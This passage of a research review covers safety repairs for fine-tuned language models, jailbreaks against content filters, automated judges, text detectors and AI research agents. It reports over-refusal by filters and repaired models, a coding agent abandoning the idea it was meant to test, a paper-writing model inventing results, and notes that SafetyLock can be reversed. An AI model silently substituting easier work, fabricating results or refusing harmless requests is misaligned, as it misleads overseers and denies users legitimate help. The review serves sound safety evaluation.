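The improvement is large in almost every row, and it remained large when the team used far more harmful data. After training on 10,000 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 3.46% with SafetyLock and 62.31% without it. Mistral-Large-2 is the weakest case. After explicitly harmful tuning, only 1.52% of its answers got the worst rating, but its average rating was 2.28, compared with 1.36 for Llama-3-8B. Many of its answers must have been rated between harmless and fully harmful, and the harmful-answer rate doesn't count those.

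Some of the numbers can't be right as printed. One of HEx-PHI's 330 prompts is 0.30%, so the 0.03% for Llama-3-8B may have a misplaced decimal point. The 5.58% for Llama-3-70B doesn't match any whole number of HEx-PHI prompts either, but it does match 29 of AdvBench's 520, so it may be in the wrong column. These errors are too small to change the overall result, but they make the exact figures less trustworthy.

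SafetyLock also made a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B more resistant to jailbreaks. DeepInception, which wraps a harmful request in layers of fiction, succeeded 98% of the time without SafetyLock and 2% with it. For PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, the rate fell from 70% to 14%.

SafetyLock appeared to affect ordinary use only slightly. The model with SafetyLock answered 98.1% of 500 Alpaca requests normally, compared with 99.4% before and 26.8% with DINM, and its score on simple arithmetic problems fell from 86.33% to 85.57%. The safety scores reported alongside the 98.1% match those of the model tuned on ordinary instructions, so the figure probably doesn't describe the model tuned on harmful answers. Everyday Alpaca requests are also an easy test of over-refusal, which is most likely when a harmless question sounds dangerous.

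Retraining worked about as well as SafetyLock: supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 safety examples lowered the average harmfulness rating to 1.03, compared with 1.04 for SafetyLock, but took 779 seconds. Zhu and colleagues advertise a time of under 0.01 seconds for SafetyLock, which covers only adding the finished vectors to a model. Extracting the vectors takes 2 to 10 minutes, once for each original model. SafetyLock therefore saves minutes on a single fine-tuned model. For a company hosting 1,000 of them, retraining one after another would take about nine days, while SafetyLock would still take roughly 10 minutes.

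### Who can use it

SafetyLock suits a provider that lets customers fine-tune a model but runs the fine-tuned model on its own computers. The customer can supply harmful training data but can't change the weights or activations directly, so the provider can add the vectors after every fine-tuning job.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the lock is "symmetric", meaning that anyone with access to the weights or activations could work out how to undo it. If the original model is public, an attacker could compute the same vectors and subtract them from the biases. Han and Takahashi warn that reversing the sign of their own, similar patch could weaken refusals, and SafetyLock's vectors pose the same risk.

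*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) found that tests of such defenses can easily make them look more durable than they are. It advised researchers to limit their claims to a precisely defined attacker. For SafetyLock, that would be an attacker who can fine-tune the model and write prompts but can't alter the final model the provider runs.

### The one outside test

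SafetyLock has no known peer-reviewed version, and Han and Takahashi still cited it as a preprint in 2026. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists it among methods that use the original model to repair a fine-tuned one. There is no known direct replication on the three models used in the original study. Han and Takahashi ran the only known independent test, to compare SafetyLock with their own method.

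They took eight public models related to Llama-3.2-1B and applied vectors that the SafetyLock team had released. They also tried RESTA, which adds a "safety vector" to the weights themselves, and their own Safety Direction Adapter (SDA). Higher scores are better in every column:

| Repair | Safety | Resistance to cyber misuse | Harmless requests accepted | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
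| None | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| SDA | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |

SafetyLock restored safety in this test too, more than reversing the average drop of 4.9 points that fine-tuning had caused. But the models then accepted only about half as many harmless requests as before and lost nearly all their general ability. Many of these requests were chosen because they sound dangerous, which may explain much of the difference from the 98.1% in the original paper.

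The comparison has several weaknesses. The models are tiny, and even the original Llama-3.2-1B scored only 16.9 out of 100 on general ability, so the collapse may not carry over to larger ones. Han and Takahashi fixed α at 6, the top of the range that worked best on the Llama models in the original paper, and didn't try a lower value. They derived SDA's direction from other prompts in the same benchmarks they used for scoring, an advantage SafetyLock didn't have. The three language models that judged the answers all agreed on just 22.4% of them. The results are good reason to suspect an over-refusal problem, but it may be less severe in an 8-billion-weight model.

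### Defenses proposed in 2026

SDA also takes a direction from the original model and reuses it, but it changes weight matrices instead of adding a constant. For a matrix W and a safety direction v of length 1, the change is

ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

This strengthens the part of the matrix's output that already points along v, by an amount set by λ. An output with no component along v is unchanged, whereas SafetyLock would still shift it. SDA had milder side effects on the small Llama models, but its benefit shrank as model size increased. The average score rose by only 0.6 points on models based on Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.4 on those based on Qwen3.5-27B, where the models accepted fewer harmless requests.

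Aliev and colleagues object that changing a fine-tuned model's weights can damage what it has just learned, while a general-purpose safety filter may miss failures specific to that model. Their system, HyperSafe, leaves the weights unchanged and attaches a small side network, about 3% to 4% of the model's size. A second network generates the side network's weights from the activations that the fine-tuned model produces on a few sample prompts. The side network scores each incoming prompt, refuses those it judges harmful, and passes the rest to the fine-tuned model. On fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B that the system hadn't seen in training, harmful answers fell from 19–31% to below 1%, and task accuracy stayed within 1% on average. HyperSafe avoids pushing every prompt in the same direction, but how often it refuses harmless prompts depends on how accurately the side network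 classifies them, and someone with the weights could remove that network.

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues intervene earlier, while the provider is still fine-tuning the model. They record the original model's final hidden state for a few dangerous questions. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the new model's hidden states for those questions close to the recorded ones. When 10% of the training data was harmful, the model gave harmful answers 70.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 5.68% of the time with their method, which used eight such questions and didn't reduce average task performance. The machine learning conference ICML lists the paper as a 2026 poster, whereas SafetyLock has no conference publication. But the method can't repair a model that has already been fine-tuned, which SafetyLock was designed to do.

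These methods are hard to rank because most teams damage their own model, repair it and score it with their own judge, as Seth and colleagues point out. Their library runs many repair methods through the same tests, though SafetyLock isn't among the methods they list. On the Llama-3.2-3B model whose refusal rate had dropped to 13.6%, adding a safety vector to the weights raised the rate to 68.0%, repeating the fine-tuning with a safety constraint raised it to 89.0%, and training the model to "unlearn" harmful answers raised it to 99.1%. The last two rates are higher than the original model's 78.1%, but a refusal rate on harmful prompts doesn't measure how many harmless requests those models would now refuse.

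## Studies of automated judges and AI researchers

Many of the results so far depend on a program's judgment of a text. A classifier decided which of SafeEdit's answers were safe, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers in the SafetyLock tests. Yang has co-written several papers that bear on when a program can replace a person in judging which of two answers is better, who wrote a passage, or whether a research paper deserves publication. Programs judge faster and more cheaply than people, but their errors can be systematic, and a model trained to score well with a flawed judge can learn to exploit its flaws.

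### Comparing two answers: PandaLM

In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to compare two answers to the same instruction. Yang is fifth of the 14 authors. PandaLM outputs "1", "2" or "Tie", followed by a reason and its own reference answer. The team wanted to choose training settings for other models without paying annotators or sending data to an outside company. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on 300,000 comparisons that GPT-3.5 had labeled. GPT-3.5's verdict sometimes depended on which answer came first, so they discarded comparisons where swapping the order changed the result.

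Three hired experts labeled the test data. The team dropped pairs on which the experts disagreed widely, cutting about 2,500 pairs to 999 and probably making the test easier. The 7-billion-weight PandaLM matched the human label 59.3% of the time, compared with 63.0% for GPT-3.5, 66.5% for GPT-4 and 66.9% for the 70-billion-weight PandaLM. Always choosing the second answer would have scored 47.2%. A 7-billion-weight version trained to give only a verdict, without a reason or reference answer, did no better than that.

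Ties explain much of the disagreement. The team showed each judge every pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. The smaller PandaLM therefore had 297 ties, compared with 105 for people, so at least 192 of its roughly 400 errors were ties on pairs where people had a preference.

A judge that is wrong on four in ten pairs of answers can still be useful for comparing whole models, where single errors matter less. The team used the smaller PandaLM to choose among 80 training configurations for each of five models. On average, human experts then preferred the resulting model's answer in about 80 of 170 cases and the answer of a model with standard settings in 25. However, the same five models had supplied the answers in PandaLM's training data. On unfamiliar questions from law-school admission tests, the smaller PandaLM's accuracy was only 47%, measured against GPT-4's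 judgments rather than people's.

Yang also co-wrote *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023), which organizes the subject by what to evaluate, where and how.

### Detecting machine-written text

*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2023) presents a test for machine-written text that needs no labeled training examples. Yang is fourth of the five authors. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing one. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a later paper that extends the test, a model that has read "President" gives "Joe" a probability of 37%, "Biden" 24% and "Donald" 11%. Bao and colleagues hypothesize that machines favor likely words more than people do, because people choose words to express a meaning.

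The test first runs a language model over the passage to find the probability of each word that actually appears, given the words before it. At every position it then samples alternative words from a model, 10,000 times by default, while keeping the preceding text fixed. Finally, it compares the actual words with the alternatives:

d = (log p(x) − μ) ÷ σ

Here log p(x) is the sum of the logarithms of the actual words' probabilities, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the same sum for the sampled alternatives. If d exceeds a chosen threshold, the test labels the passage as machine-written. In the team's examples, machine texts scored around 3 and human texts around 0.

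Suppose that at each of 36 positions one word has a probability of 1/2 and two others have 1/4 each. Their base-2 logarithms are −1, −2 and −2, which, weighted by probability, average −1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over all 36 positions, μ = −54 and σ = 0.5 × √36 = 3. A text that uses the most likely word 27 times has log p(x) = −45 and scores 3, while one that uses it 18 times has log p(x) = −54 and scores 0. A program that sampled words according to these probabilities would also use the most likely word about 18 times. The test therefore works only if generators favor likely words more than these probabilities do, as happens under common settings that rule out unlikely words.

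The older DetectGPT rewrote each passage about 100 times and ran a model on every version. Fast-DetectGPT gets all its probabilities from a single pass, which cut the time for one set of experiments from about 22 hours to 4 minutes, a 340-fold speedup. The team measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one. Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.99 on five open models, compared with 0.96 for DetectGPT. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose word probabilities were unavailable, the team used other models as substitutes and got 0.93, compared with 0.72. On stories, Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. Catching 89% of GPT-4's texts meant wrongly flagging up to 10% of human ones.

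Yafu Li, Qintong Li and colleagues (2023), in *MAGE*, tested detectors on more varied material. Yang is seventh of nine authors on the version published in 2024. The team collected human writing from ten datasets and generated matching texts with 27 models. For a harder test, they paired news, dialogue, biomedical answers and film reviews from new sources with texts by GPT-4, which the detectors had not seen in training. The best detector caught 99.14% of GPT-4's texts but also flagged 47.5% of the human ones. After the team adjusted the threshold using a small sample of labeled texts, the detector caught 84.12%, the figure in the published abstract, and flagged 11.2% of human texts. The adjusted detector caught only 37% when GPT-3.5 had first reworded the texts.

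Later tests show why the threshold matters. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) ran detectors on about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles published between 2012 and 2017, before the public could use GPT models. Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 2.97% of them, about 500 articles, as machine-generated, while Binoculars and GPTZero flagged only 0.04% and 0.12%. In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT detected 69% to 79% of machine-generated texts when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms, and 85% to 95% when it allowed 5%, even with access to the model that generated them. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) still describes MAGE as especially challenging when the threshold is fixed in advance.

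The best detectors have since become much more accurate. In November 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) reported in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a prompt, caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the paper's authors, also caught 97% and flagged no human texts. Mixed authorship was harder to detect. The best model judged the prose correctly 81% of the time when a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the text. Human performance is a low standard for this task, though, because the annotators in MAGE averaged 54.5%, barely better than guessing.

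### Safety filters and false alarms

A company that runs a chatbot can use filters to block harmful requests before they reach the model and harmful answers before they reach the user. Most studies of jailbreaks test the model without these filters. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, December 2025), later published in the Findings of ACL 2026, tested the model with them in place. The Anthology files the paper under an unverified Linyi Yang, but the preprint gives his affiliation as SUSTech, so he is almost certainly the Linyi Yang covered in this report.

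The team assembled 417 harmful requests in ten categories and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They applied ten jailbreak techniques to seven models, including GPT-4o, and checked the prompts and answers with six filters. At least one filter detected nearly every technique. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, usually let less than 5% of the jailbreaks through. Published success rates for jailbreaks may therefore overstate the danger to a system with good filters, at least from attackers who haven't adapted their prompts to those filters.

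The team also ran the filters on the original requests, without any jailbreak:

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 77% | 5% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard flagged nearly all jailbreaks, but it also flagged every harmless request, so its flags don't distinguish between the two. SafeEdit's classifier errs in the other direction by labeling meaningless repetition as safe.

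The main finding doesn't depend on PromptGuard, because o3 also caught nearly everything. But o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per sample, and it flagged one in seven harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, o3 would flag about 140 harmless requests for each harmful one it caught. The false-alarm rate should be lower in ordinary use, because the harmless test requests, such as those about the history of bomb technology, were deliberately close to dangerous topics. LlamaGuard was faster and had fewer false alarms, but it missed nearly half the jailbreaks that used one technique against GPT-4o.

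### Training a writer against an automated reviewer

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write machine learning papers and another, CycleReviewer, to review them. Yang is the last of seven authors and one of two corresponding authors. The writing model receives a list of references and produces three papers. CycleReviewer simulates several referees and averages their scores on a scale from 1 to 10. The highest- and lowest-scoring papers are then used as a pair to train the writing model to produce papers more like the better one. The cycle repeats with the updated model.

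To save time, the team had the writing model invent its experimental results, as the paper discloses. CycleReviewer therefore rewarded papers for looking convincing, whether or not their methods would have worked.

CycleReviewer was trained on the reviews of 4,189 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Its scores differed from the average of the other human reviewers' scores by 0.92 points, compared with 1.16 for an individual human reviewer. The abstract reports a 26.89% reduction in error, but these figures give 21%. This is a weak test of judgment, because a program can keep its average error low by giving scores near the middle of the scale.

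The writing model's papers averaged 5.36, slightly above the 5.24 that CycleReviewer gave to human preprints. When the team generated 100 papers at a time and kept the one that CycleReviewer scored highest, the average rose to 7.02. Three NLP researchers then rated papers chosen in this way:

| Papers | CycleReviewer's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers by people | 5.69 | 6.4 |
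| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| AI Scientist, an earlier system | 4.31 | 3.6 |

CycleReviewer rated the selected papers well above accepted human papers, but the researchers rated them below the average ICLR submission, which had scored 5.5. The human scores for accepted papers come from ICLR's own reviewers and cover a different set of papers, so the first row is only a rough comparison. Still, this reversal is expected when papers are chosen by an imperfect judge's score, because the selection includes papers that the judge overrates. Selection raised the score by 1.66 points, while the training loop had added only 0.24, so most of the inflation probably came from selection. The human ratings still show progress over AI Scientist.

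The team also tried to prevent misuse. They applied SafetyLock before releasing the models, required users to disclose AI involvement, and used Fast-DetectGPT to identify the models' output. The detector was correct about 98% of the time on papers and 95% on reviews.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepReview*, tried to make the reviewer more thorough. Their model, DeepReviewer, can work in three stages. It first checks novelty by writing questions about the paper and searching the literature for related work. It then assesses the paper from several reviewers' perspectives and suggests improvements. Finally, it checks its criticisms against evidence in the paper. The team built the training data from 13,378 ICLR submissions and their reviews, using other language models to write out the intermediate steps.

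Google's language model Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking judged DeepReviewer's reviews better than those of OpenAI's o1 in 88.21% of comparisons and better than those of DeepSeek-R1 in 80.20%. Gemini had also helped write DeepReviewer's training data, so it may have favored reviews that resembled its own output.

DeepReviewer did less well in comparisons with real ICLR ratings. The correlation between its ranking of papers and the human ranking was 0.36 for 2024 and 0.40 for 2025, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlations for the 70-billion-weight CycleReviewer were lower, at 0.34 and 0.27. Given two papers, DeepReviewer picked the one with the higher human rating 62% to 64% of the time. It predicted 68.8% of the 2025 acceptance decisions correctly, but rejecting every paper would have scored 68.9%. Zhu and colleagues say they are not proposing to replace human reviewers.

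### What limits AI researchers

CycleResearcher left the experiments to other programs. In 2025, Yang co-wrote a position paper, *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*, which argued that running experiments was the main obstacle for AI scientists. According to the paper, an AI system that proposes plausible ideas still can't do science if it can't carry out the experiments needed to test them.

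In an early 2026 case study, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra gave language models four research ideas. Three of the attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. In one, the coding agent ran into time limits while training a complicated planning system and replaced it with a simpler standard method, abandoning the idea it was meant to test. The fourth produced a paper that a venue for AI-written research accepted.

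By mid-2026, newer agents could do the engineering, but their research was still poor. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. The original authors graded the agents' two papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

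The agents' initial hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents dismissed promising ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The graders may have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Two papers are also a small sample, and stronger models have since appeared, though a second run on one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

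These results count against the position paper's diagnosis if "implementation" means only writing and running code. The diagnosis is more plausible if the word also includes deciding which experiment would settle a question, because the agents often failed at that.

Automated reviewers did not solve the problem. The agents' own review program never recommended acceptance, and its reviews included many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents needed to redesign the research, but they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead. They also gave too much weight to a lenient outside program that had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the stricter program may simply reject everything, which its results can't rule out because both papers deserved rejection. As with PromptGuard, testing the program would require examples that it should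 accept.

Human reviewers are inconsistent too. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. That limits how accurately any program can predict a conference's decisions and is one reason Kirgis and colleagues asked the original authors to do the grading.

ResearStudio, which Yang and Yixuan Weng presented in 2025, lets a user step in while an AI agent is doing research. Most research agents run to the end once started, so a mistake affects every later step before a user can correct it. ResearStudio writes each step into a plan the user can read, and shows every action and file change as it happens. The user can pause the agent, edit its plan or code, run commands and let it continue. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, someone watching could have noticed after five hours that the agent was ignoring the other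 methods it had planned to try.

The ResearStudio abstract reports that the system outperformed OpenAI's DeepResearch and Manus on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, when it ran without human help. Yang and Weng take this as evidence that a system can perform well on its own and still allow close human control. But the score from these unaided runs doesn't measure how much a user's corrections improve the research.
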